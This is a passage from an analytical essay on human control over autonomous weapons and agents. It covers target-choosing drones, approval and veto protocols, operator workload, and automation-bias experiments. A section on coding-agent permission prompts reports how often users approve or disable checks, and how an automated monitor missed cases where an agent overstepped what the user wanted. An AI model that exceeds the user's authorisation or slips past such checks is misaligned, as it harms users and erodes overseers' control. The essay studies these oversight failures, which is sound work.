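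A Swedish demonstration in January 2026 gives better evidence of what such a system can do, though under much easier conditions. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) describes a small drone that found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission and its parameters, and a pilot stood by with a working link but didn't intervene. If they also set the value of each type of vehicle, the drone's ranking applied their decision, much as Arkin's table would. But a list of values doesn't cover what is near the target, such as an ambulance parked behind the engineering vehicle, and the demonstration didn't test such a case.

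The first reported civilian deaths followed in July, when a small Russian drone crashed into a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target. They examined the wreckage of this drone and several others. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that they found an Nvidia computer module and object-recognition code that was still readable.

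Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, and other reporters called the drone fully autonomous. But The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that operators had directed the aircraft, so people had made at least part of the decision. These reports all go back to a *New York Times* article that relies largely on Ukrainian officials and experts. Readable code can show what the software could recognise, but more evidence is needed to show what it selected on 6 July. If the investigators are right, people chose the approximate strike area and the software chose the target within it. The strike killed three civilians in a place where the ICRC's limits would have prohibited such a weapon from operating.

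### How long a decision stays good

Even a torpedo-like weapon can carry out a decision that is no longer right. Suppose a pilot locks on to a truck carrying soldiers. Before the drone arrives, a bus may pull up beside the truck, or the soldiers may climb out with their hands up. The truck is still in the picture, so the tracking software keeps steering the drone towards it. The pilot can break off the attack if the link works, and CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the autonomous functions. If the link fails, the drone continues the attack even though the pilot would now call it off.

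With terminal guidance, the interval between lock and impact is short. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, 500 metres in 18 seconds and two kilometres in 72 seconds. A person walking briskly can cover about 25 metres in 18 seconds and 100 metres in 72. Longer lock ranges protect drones from jamming, but they also give bystanders more time to walk into the blast area.

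The model for the civilian lorries can also estimate how long a decision remains valid. If events that would change the decision occur at random, on average c times an hour, the chance that it still holds after t hours is e^(−ct). Beside a busy market, such an event might occur every ten minutes on average, so the decision would have a 97% chance of still holding after 18 seconds and an 89% chance after 72 seconds, but almost none after an hour. On an empty steppe, with one such event every ten hours, the chance after an hour would still be 90%. The rates are invented, but differences of this size are realistic, and they explain why a drone that searches an area for an hour poses a different problem from one that flies the last 500 metres by itself.

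Designers could give each approval an expiry time, after which the drone disarms unless a person renews it. The commander would set a longer time for the steppe than for the market. Beside the market, the longest time the commander could accept might be shorter than the drone's flight to the target after lock-on. The pilot would then have to either fly the drone closer before locking on, which risks losing the link, or give up the attack.

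## Asking a person during the mission

An automated pilot has to ask a person if its approval has expired and needs renewing, and a drone has to ask if it needs a decision that its orders don't cover. Asking protects human judgement only if the request reaches someone who has time to understand it. Designers also have to decide beforehand what the machine does if nobody answers.

### When the machine should ask

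The simplest trigger for asking a person is a rule that people write into the orders, such as one requiring the robots near the hospital ship to get permission before using lethal force. In TNO's patterns, the trigger can also be a person noticing civilians on the screen or a drone flagging a sensitive situation itself.

In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin propose a narrower condition for asking a person. They reserve the word "ethics" for cases where rules conflict or no rule applies. A soldier with orders to spare civilians and to neutralise anyone armed faces such a conflict when he meets an armed civilian. A robot in that position would give authority to the operator, display the relevant information, and keep checking that the operator's decision respects the laws of war.

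A program can detect a conflict between rules fairly easily, because it can work out that one rule forbids an action that another requires. A missing rule, as in the case of the submarine that passed the life raft, is harder to detect.

Gros and colleagues would also let the robot take over from the operator if it detects that the operator is exhausted or is aiming at a civilian. If the robot only blocks a shot, as Arkin's ethical governor does, a mistake usually does little harm. But a robot that takes over the whole mission because its software rates the operator as too tired would be making mission decisions itself, probably when they are hardest.

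A request also has to include enough information for the operator to make a decision. "Descend to 80 metres? Yes/No" gives the operator no information about the market. A better request would show the live picture, the estimated number of people below, how reliable that estimate is, and what the drone will do if nobody answers. It could also offer an alternative, such as waiting until the truck drives on. However, each extra item takes time to read, and the truck may leave before the operator decides.

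### What silence means

On the ten-step scale, *approval* is step 5, where the machine acts only if a person says yes, and *veto* is step 6, where it acts unless a person says no in time. Researchers also call these management by consent and management by exception. If the operator always answers in time, the two give the same result.

An operator may stay silent because she agrees, because she is still thinking, because she is busy with another drone, or because the request never arrived. Under veto, all of these count as consent. Even silence caused by a jammed radio link counts, unless the designer has written a separate rule for lost contact. The operator's console could confirm that a request has arrived, and she could press a key when she starts reading it. These signals would show that she was undecided rather than absent, but they would not give her more time to decide.

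Some machines have a harmless fallback when time runs out. The drone over the market can stay at its present height, and a patrol boat can keep its distance and sound a horn. An interceptor with seconds to stop a missile has none, so its designers have to choose whether it acts.

A simple calculation shows what that choice depends on. Suppose a share p of the machine's proposals are wrong. Acting on a wrong one does harm W, and failing to act on a right one does harm L. If nobody answers, acting does less harm on average only if

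pW < (1 − p)L

If a commander considers a wrongful attack ten times as bad as a missed one, the system may treat silence as approval only if fewer than one proposal in eleven is wrong. Defence against missiles over open sea might meet that condition, and crews of the Patriot air-defence system can choose an automatic mode for such attacks. An attack on people in a town probably wouldn't meet it. The value of p also has to come from unanswered proposals, which may be wrong more often than average because operators take longest over the doubtful ones.

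W and L are moral judgements, and they involve the same difficulty of comparing lives with military advantage that Arkin's table had. Whoever decides what the system does when the operator doesn't answer has therefore already decided every case the operator doesn't get to. This is prior control, even though the interface seems to offer a decision in real time.

### The time budget

A person can make a real decision only if

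time available ≥ detection + transmission + understanding + deciding + acting

In an invented example, an armed uncrewed boat is guarding a harbour when a speedboat approaches at 25 metres a second. The guard boat detects the speedboat at 1,500 metres and has to fire before it comes within 500 metres. The speedboat covers the 1,000 metres between in 40 seconds, so there are at most 40 seconds to ask a person and get an answer.

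| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The guard boat detects the speedboat and classifies it as a possible threat | 6 |
| The request reaches the operator | 2 |
| The operator understands the situation | 12 |
| The operator decides | 10 |
| The answer reaches the guard boat, which fires or holds fire | 5 |
| Total | 35 |

With one speedboat, the operator has five seconds to spare. If four arrive together, the guard boat can carry out its own steps for all of them at once, but those steps still take 13 of the 40 seconds. This leaves the operator 27 seconds, or less than seven for each speedboat, to do work that took 22 seconds for one.

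The operator can't solve this by considering all four boats at once, because people work on only one complex problem at a time. The others have to wait. If she spends the full 22 seconds on one boat, she has five seconds left for the other three.

Suppose one of the four boats is carrying a bomb, and the operator picks one boat at random to examine. Under approval, there is a 75% chance that the bomber is among the three she doesn't reach and gets through. Under veto, the guard boat fires on all three, at least two of which are harmless and one of which might be carrying the woman in labour.

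More operators would help, though autonomy is supposed to reduce their number. Better sensors could also help. If the guard boat detected the speedboats at 3,000 metres, it would have 100 seconds, and the operator could spend almost 22 seconds on each boat. Improving low-level functions can therefore give the operator more time for moral judgement, as long as the picture from 3,000 metres is good enough to judge by.

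### How many machines one person can supervise

Over a whole mission, the usual measure of an operator's capacity depends on two quantities. *Neglect time* is how long a machine can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to put that right. While one machine works unattended, the operator can deal with others, so

machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

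The "+ 1" is the machine that the operator is attending to. The operator with fifty drones, each of which needs a decision every ten minutes, has an interaction time of 12 seconds and a neglect time of 588 seconds, which gives 588/12 + 1 = 50. If a proper decision takes a minute, the neglect time is 540 seconds and the capacity falls to 540/60 + 1 = 10.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argue that even this is too optimistic, because machines also wait. Some wait in a queue while the operator deals with another machine. Others wait because the operator hasn't noticed that they need anything. The corrected formula is

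machines per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits a minute on average, the capacity falls from 10 to 540/120 + 1 = 5.5, so in practice to five.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Once operators turned to an aircraft with a problem, they took 82 seconds on average to solve it. Aircraft in a queue waited 35 seconds. When operators failed to notice a problem, the aircraft waited 264 seconds on average. These unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the calculated capacity by 36 to 67%, depending on the display.

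The figures in seconds don't transfer to real missions, because the simulation ran several times faster than real time and only three people used each display. The proportions are more informative. Most of the delay comes before the operator realises there is anything to decide, so a designer who speeds up the exchange between person and machine shortens only the smaller part.

The maximum from the uncorrected formula also requires the operator to be busy 100% of the time, but several earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that performance gets much worse above 70%. If each drone needs one minute of attention in every ten, staying at 70% means controlling seven drones instead of ten.

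Queueing theory gives one reason. If requests arrive at random and each takes S seconds to answer, the average wait before the operator starts on one is

ρS / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of time the operator is busy. With S at 60 seconds, the wait is 30 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, 70 seconds at 70% and 270 seconds at 90%. The formula assumes a large fleet and overstates the waits in a small one, but they rise steeply there as well. An operator can therefore have enough time on average and still regularly miss a 40-second deadline.

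### Approval and veto in the simulator

Experiments have produced conflicting results about which protocol works better. In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had twelve people control one, two or four simulated aircraft by hand, by approval or by veto. The advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5% of the time for the others. Participants performed clearly better with approval than with manual control or veto, plausibly because approval took over much of the work but still made them look at each proposal.

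The MIT experiment with four aircraft had a different result. In its veto version, the computer gave the operator 30 seconds to object before arming and firing the weapons itself. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) report in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that the veto version performed best on several measures, but also led to more cases in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target by mistake. With so few participants, this increase could partly be chance. But it is what one would expect if veto speeds up routine work by removing the moment at which someone has to look. A commander would probably care more about the friendly targets than the time saved.

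Giving operators a veto also freed less of their attention than the designers might have hoped. Operators still lost track of aircraft, which reduced the calculated capacity by 36%. The worst version warned them of busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the aircraft. Designers therefore have to count even helpful advice as a demand on attention.

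Approval can also fail when a person has both the authority to refuse and a reason to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, in which either the instruction had incompatible goals or the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the proposed action go ahead.

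The pilots did particularly badly when the problem lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and worst when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute this to poor feedback and to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what the system would do. A drone operator could have the same trouble. She may approve "get a better view of the truck" expecting the camera to zoom in, while the drone starts to descend over the market. A request that gives the new height and the number of people underneath would make that mistake less likely. Operators may also trust the proposal too much, but even an operator who trusts nothing can misunderstand what she is approving.

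### Changing workloads and simpler commands

The number of machines an operator supervises can change during a mission as drones crash, run out of power or join from elsewhere. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how people cope with these changes. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their workload.

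Workload tended to be higher after a small reduction in the number of drones, and lower after a small increase, than it was for people who had watched the new number throughout. Larger changes removed both effects, but adding eight or more drones made people less accurate. An interface that counts only the drones now in the air may therefore give a wrong estimate of how ready its operator is for another request. The evidence is indirect, because spotting a missing colour is very different from deciding about an attack. Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most monitoring, which would leave people to handle new problems.

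Operators may have more attention for those problems if they don't have to steer. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), 24 people in virtual reality used a robot sheepdog to drive a flock of 25 simulated animals into a pen. They either steered the dog with a joystick or gave it commands to circle left, circle right, drive the flock or stop. They penned an average of 20 animals with commands and 10 with the joystick, and rated their workload at 9.66 with commands and 11.87 with the joystick on a 21-point scale.

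Ten of the 24 participants nevertheless preferred the joystick, and one said they liked "to have control over the agent at all times". Fourteen suggested combining the two. The result supports giving machines low-level autonomy, at least where programmers know how to do the task well, as they did here. It doesn't show that participants used the attention they saved to make better judgements, since nobody had to decide whether the flock should go into the pen.

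In TNO's virtual-reality trial, by contrast, several soldiers worried about having to approve too many of the robots' activities. Teams of three soldiers and five robots searched for victims or possible attackers after an explosion in a block of flats, which might have been an accident or an attack. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore added a limit on communication to the requirements for the next design, and they suggest more prior control as a way to meet it.

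The suggestion is reasonable, but the trial mainly recorded how much control the soldiers felt they had. Van Diggelen and colleagues separately recommend measuring whether a person has the expertise, time and awareness to decide well. A person can feel in control without being able to decide well, as the 757 pilots suggest: they were formally in control and still let through actions they should have stopped. The soldiers' comments are therefore better evidence of how many requests they would tolerate than of how many they could answer well.

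### Permission prompts for software agents

Much larger numbers come from programs that write and run code on a user's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code was designed to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that people stop paying close attention after a while. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

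A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. OpenAI uses a second program, instead of the user, to review requests from its coding agent, Codex. In a sample from March 2026, that program approved 99.1% of requests.

A controlled test by Anthropic gives better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The operator who has to decide every twelve seconds would reach her fiftieth request in ten minutes.

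An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It let 116 through, and the testers caught six of those. Adding a person behind the check would have raised the total only from 937 to 943, a small gain for more than a thousand interrupted sessions.

The comparison probably makes people look worse than they would be in a war. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, while an operator who approves an attack knows that someone may die. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. But neither point explains the finding that matters most for drones, which is that the refusal rate fell as the number of requests grew.

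People respond differently to bigger, less frequent questions. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that the same people who click through single commands will stop and think about what the work is for when they are shown a whole plan. It doesn't show that they would catch a dangerous plan, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

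Many users also avoid the questions. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. An army can remove that setting from its consoles, but it can't stop a tired operator from approving requests without reading them.

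### Asking less often

A system can make fewer requests by asking about tasks instead of individual movements. In *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the operator of a large robot fleet sets missions and approves the teams that the software forms to carry them out. The operator can also cancel missions, change their priority or deadline, and move robots between missions, while the software works out the rest. In a simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks, so an operator who approved each task would make 30 decisions instead of 450.

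The drawback is that each approval covers things the operator hasn't seen. In HECTOR, the operator can issue a mission before anyone knows how many subtasks it will involve or where they will be. This is useful after an earthquake, when "search this district for survivors" may turn into many searches that nobody would object to. But with "clear this district of fighters", each subtask would depend on who counts as a fighter, and the operator would have approved them all in advance.

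Software can instead filter the requests so only the doubtful ones reach a person. Claude Code's automated check lets ordinary actions through and blocks risky ones. The agent then usually looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

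In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The problem is the same as with "get a better view of the truck", except that here a program misjudges what the words allow. Anthropic says the check can't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

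A filter will miss some wrong proposals, and whether it is still worth using depends on how attentive the operator would be without it. Suppose a fleet makes 1,000 proposals, 10 of which are wrong. A tired operator who reviews them all and catches 5% of the wrong ones would let nine or ten through. A filter with Anthropic's error rates would send her about 12 proposals, about eight of them wrong. She would have time to review those carefully, and good reason to. But one or two wrong proposals would go ahead without anyone seeing them.

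An operator who gets only 12 requests in a shift also has to work out each time where the drone is, what it has been doing and why it sent the request. Cummings and Mitchell suspected that this reorientation causes part of the delay, but they couldn't measure it separately. In the harbour, reorientation would take up some of the 12 seconds the operator had for understanding the situation. If she needed 30 seconds for that step, the whole decision would take 53 seconds, but the speedboat would arrive in 40.

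## Experiments on judgement when time is short

If a single speedboat enters the harbour, the operator gets her full 22 seconds to understand the situation and decide, but she could still just confirm whatever the guard boat proposes. The log would show a human decision whether or not she had judged the situation herself, so experiments are needed to find out whether people in her position do.

Three things can weaken the operator's judgement, and people debating human control often treat them as one problem. She may have too little time to think. The guard boat's proposal may sway her, which could happen even if she had plenty of time. And if she has been busy with another boat, she may not know what this one has been doing for the past ten minutes. The remedy depends on the cause. A better sensor, for example, would give her more time but wouldn't make the proposal any less persuasive.

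*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what the machine does not report. An operator who fires on a fishing boat because the screen labels it a threat makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a bomber because the screen shows nothing makes an error of omission. People can also make the opposite error, called *algorithm aversion*, and reject advice from a machine that is right more often than they are.

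### Ninety seconds instead of five minutes

To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers have to give people the same task with more time and with less. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, came close to this. Sixteen people, mostly MIT students, matched missiles on ships with planned strikes. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its target. Participants also had to favour urgent strikes, missiles with a good chance of hitting, and ships due back in port soon. They could match the missiles by hand or press a button to have software make a plan. The software's plan met the fixed requirements but was usually not the best solution.

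In one session, the participants had five minutes to plan the strikes. In the other, new orders after three and a half minutes reversed the strike priorities, leaving 90 seconds to redo the plan. The odds of using the software roughly doubled in the session with the tighter deadline. Someone with a 30% chance of using it in the first session would have a 46% chance in the second. The plans scored about equally well in both sessions, perhaps because the software made up for the lost time or because 90 seconds was still enough to plan well. With only sixteen people, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

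The result is suggestive, but the orders changed along with the deadline, and new orders give people a reason to ask for a fresh plan even when they have plenty of time. Pressure also kept some people from using the software, as several participants said afterwards that they should have used it once the orders changed but had been too rushed to think of it. The best plan under pressure came from someone who accepted the software's solution as good enough and then improved it by reassigning two missiles.

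According to earlier research reviewed by Boussemart and colleagues, people in a hurry work faster, search less, and drop the details they consider least important. They may also stick to a familiar method when a better one is available. Dropping details could be the most serious effect for moral judgement. An operator who sees the speedboat's course as essential and the people on its deck as a detail will disregard the people first, and may not notice the omission.

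### The pull of a recommendation

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineering professor, studied recommendations for a new version of the Tomahawk cruise missile. Older Tomahawks flew to the target planners had set. Commanders would be able to redirect the new one in flight, or have it circle until a target appeared, such as an air-defence launcher that reveals its position when it starts transmitting. A single strike could involve 128 missiles, so someone would have to choose quickly which one to divert.

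Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, split the choice of missile into steps. They would leave the computer to find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead, which is a routine search. Choosing the best of those missiles takes judgement, because the person may know something the software doesn't, such as an intelligence agency's warning that a more important target will probably appear in half an hour.

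They then tested whether the computer should recommend a missile at all. Sixty-four engineering students had 90 minutes of training, passed a quiz and worked with printed sketches of a display. One version showed only the data on each missile, while the other also marked suggested solutions. They compared the two versions on how long the students took and whether they chose correctly. More automation did not necessarily improve performance, and the test revealed a potential for automation bias, so they kept automation of the retargeting decision to a minimum in the design. The experiment did not compare different deadlines, and students working on paper did not face the time pressure of a missile running out of fuel.

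*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 135 students and then 423 adults online carried out twelve simulated drone missions. To make the stakes feel higher, participants were first shown pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. On each mission, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot agreed or disagreed, participants answered again, and then they fired a missile or withdrew.

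The robot had introduced itself by saying that it could process such images but could make mistakes. In fact, it did not analyse the images and disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identification reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
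| Decision on firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The photographs went by quickly, but participants could take as long as they liked to decide. A recommendation can therefore change most people's minds even when they have no deadline. When the robot agreed with them, participants who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was worthless.

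The robot's appearance made little difference. Students deferred to a projected robot about as often as to one in the room. Online, people changed their identifications in 65% of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its verdict as text, and in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid. A label on the harbour operator's screen might therefore influence the operator almost as much as a talking robot would.

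These participants had no military training, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task didn't resemble real target identification. It also tested moral judgement only indirectly. Participants knew from the instructions that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so once they had decided who was in the photograph, they had little left to weigh. They changed their decisions on firing about as often as their identifications. They did show some sign of moral caution. The odds of reversing an identification were about 1.6 times as high when the first answer had been "enemy" as when it had been "civilian", which suggests that people resist bad advice to kill somewhat more than bad advice to hold fire.

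### When it is reasonable to give way

People who change their minds after a machine disagrees aren't necessarily being careless. Suppose a person is right with probability h and a machine with probability m, there are only two possible answers, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m))

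When a person and a robot disagree, the robot is more likely to be right only if its accuracy, m, is greater than the person's, h. The students were right 72% of the time and the robot half the time, so the robot had a 28% chance of being right when they disagreed, and the students should have kept their answers. If the robot had been right 90% of the time, that chance would have been 78%, and they should have switched.

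Nobody told participants whether their answers were correct, so they could not know which case they were in. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given those beliefs, switching made sense, and their mistake was to think so highly of a robot they had never seen succeed. The frequent disagreements were a clue that the robot was less reliable than they thought. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the students in about a third of the missions rather than half, but twelve missions are too few to be sure of the difference.

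The same formula supports the argument that engineers should build better machines instead of worrying about trust. Holbrook and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks in which AI clearly outperforms people. They doubt that it holds where the meaning of a scene depends on its context, or where nobody can check who the dead were. An army that counts everyone it kills as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise will get accuracy figures that are too high. Even with a very good machine, the operator can contribute when she has information the software lacks, as with the warning about a second target. But she has to recognise those cases, and an operator who has learned to defer to the machine may not look for them.

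### Nine thousand amateur aircraft spotters

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whereas most experiments of this kind use small groups from one country. Participants learned to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

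People changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so they gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements. That is less often than in the drone missions, perhaps because participants could often see the identifying features for themselves.

People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch after advice from an AI. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The 16% estimate deserves some caution, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works. Half the advice was right, so switching was not always a sign of automation bias.

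People switched three to four percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which combined the shorter time limit with pictures that hid more of the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn did not vary the time limit separately, so their results can't show how three seconds more or less would affect switching.

### Sharing triage with a program

Choosing which of two sick people gets the last bed may have no right answer, unlike identifying an aircraft. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) put seven health professionals in charge of admissions during a simulated pandemic. The professionals sent each of 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. The professionals first worked alone and then tried three ways of sharing the work with a program, always in the same order.

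In one arrangement the program only gave advice. When the advice differed from the professionals' own decisions, many of them took this as a sign to change their minds. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best," but the advice came from the answers of ten people without medical expertise.

The next arrangement resembled TNO's flagging pattern. The program dealt with ordinary patients and passed the professionals those who required a moral choice, such as two patients with equal claims to one bed. Two of the professionals said this left them more time for the hard cases, but five found it difficult to keep an overview. Whenever the program filled a bed, it changed what they could do for their own patients, so they tried to follow its decisions while making their own.

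Losing track of the situation differs from being short of time or being swayed by advice. In the simulations by Cummings and Mitchell, operators lost track of their aircraft even when the software could act without them, and this led to delays. In triage, it could lead to a worse decision. A nurse who doesn't know that the program has just taken the second-last bed may give away the last one too easily. But the study didn't measure how often this happened.

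In the final arrangement the program made every decision, and the professionals could watch but not intervene. This was a form of prior control, because the program followed values they had given in a questionnaire. Patients received 1, 2 or 3 points for the severity of their illness. Each of four preferences, concerning age, profession, sex and children, could then add or subtract a quarter of a point, and patients with at least 2.5 points were eligible for a bed in intensive care. A moderately ill patient with three favoured traits and one unfavoured one would therefore score 2.5 and be eligible alongside the severely ill. A professional who had ticked "prioritise patients with children" might not have expected that answer to help a moderately ill patient qualify.

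All seven were uncomfortable with this arrangement, and four had little motivation to supervise. Some still trusted the program because it followed their stated values or because they understood its reasoning, though one said that understanding its decisions didn't mean always agreeing with them.

The study also provides rare evidence on how responsible people feel. On a five-point scale, the professionals rated their responsibility for the patients at 4.6 when the program gave advice and 4.2 when it made some of the decisions. When it made all of them, they said they didn't feel responsible for what it decided. The pattern is plausible, but the drop from 4.6 to 4.2 is equivalent to two or three people lowering their rating by one point, and fatigue or habit could explain it because everyone tried the arrangements in the same order.

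The professionals in the advice arrangement felt almost fully responsible, even though many of them changed their decisions to match the program's. A feeling of responsibility is therefore poor evidence that someone has judged independently. An army that asked its operators whether they felt responsible could get reassuring answers from people who mostly follow the program's advice.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic mistake after the researchers took the AI away, and they carried the mistake over to ambiguous cases. If the same happens with target identification, an operator who takes over when the software fails may repeat its errors.

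### Remedies that take time

The most popular remedy is for the machine to explain its advice and decisions. The triage programs did this, but the professionals left many of the explanations unread. One complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients." At about 240 words a minute, a 50-word explanation takes 12 or 13 seconds to read, which is all the time the harbour operator has to understand the situation. Several professionals thought pictures would work better than text, but the study didn't test this. The professionals found the explanations useful when they had time, so written explanations are probably better suited to planning and review than to responding to an approaching speedboat.

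An explanation can also mislead people who do read it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which oversimplified or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that prompted users to check the answer for themselves worked better. But checking also takes time, and the user needs something to check the answer against.

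A statement of uncertainty is shorter. In the aircraft survey, some participants read that the AI or analyst had undergone "extensive testing and training", while others read that testing was still under way. Describing the testing as extensive increased switching by less than two percentage points. This is a weak test of displayed uncertainty because the label described the adviser in general, not its confidence about a particular aircraft. The label was also unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it didn't help participants. The triage program did state its confidence in its advice, but alongside other explanations, so the study can't show whether stating confidence helped.

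Operators could also commit to an answer before they see the machine's, as participants did in both the drone missions and the aircraft survey. This isn't enough, since most people in the drone missions abandoned their first answer when the robot disagreed. It may still help, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Recording both answers would at least let a commander see how often an operator switches to the machine's answer and whether she is right to. But the operator would have to decide twice, and she may not have time for the second decision.

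Holbrook and colleagues also suggest a compulsory pause for thought, or advice that appears only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI among people planning healthy meals, but they didn't test either measure on decisions to kill. A compulsory pause is hard to fit into a 40-second deadline. Advice on request looks more practical, but the missile planners already had it and asked for it more often when time ran short, so this remedy might work less well under time pressure.

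### Training, and the cadets at West Point

The best recent evidence on military users comes from Kahn and colleagues, who gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Wrong AI advice changed the cadets' answers in 3.9% of trials and the public's in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be out of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI and practice scores.

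The cadets also paid more attention to the label describing the adviser's testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as unfinished, while the comparable members of the public made almost no distinction. This habit would be useful in a real system, where such a label would carry information.

Cadets reportedly rejected good advice in 44.4% of trials, and the public in 45.1%. Judging by the number of trials, these figures seem to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with. They are therefore a poor measure of algorithm aversion, and their similarity doesn't show that cadets and the public distrust good advice equally.

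Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training, which includes AI and military decision-making, probably explains the cadets' lower automation bias, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the public did, and AI chatbots became common in between. Their practice scores were also higher, with 77% correct against the public's 52%. The difference in automation bias remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the academy may admit people who are harder to sway. An experiment that trained half the cadets and tested all of them could show whether the training reduces automation bias.

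The study also does not show that the advantage holds under a shorter deadline. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, because the harder ones, with the 7-second limit, hid a feature that participants needed to check the advice. The cadets had also only just learned the task, whereas an experienced operator may have seen a system succeed hundreds of times, which could make automation bias worse. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found more errors from automation bias when a machine was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a machine is wrong once in 200 proposals, an operator gets almost no practice in catching its mistakes.

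CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, and recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. Such standards could help with the kind of misunderstanding that led the 757 pilots to approve actions they should have stopped. They would also have to test people at operational speed, since someone who can explain a system's weaknesses in a classroom may not think of them with ten seconds left.

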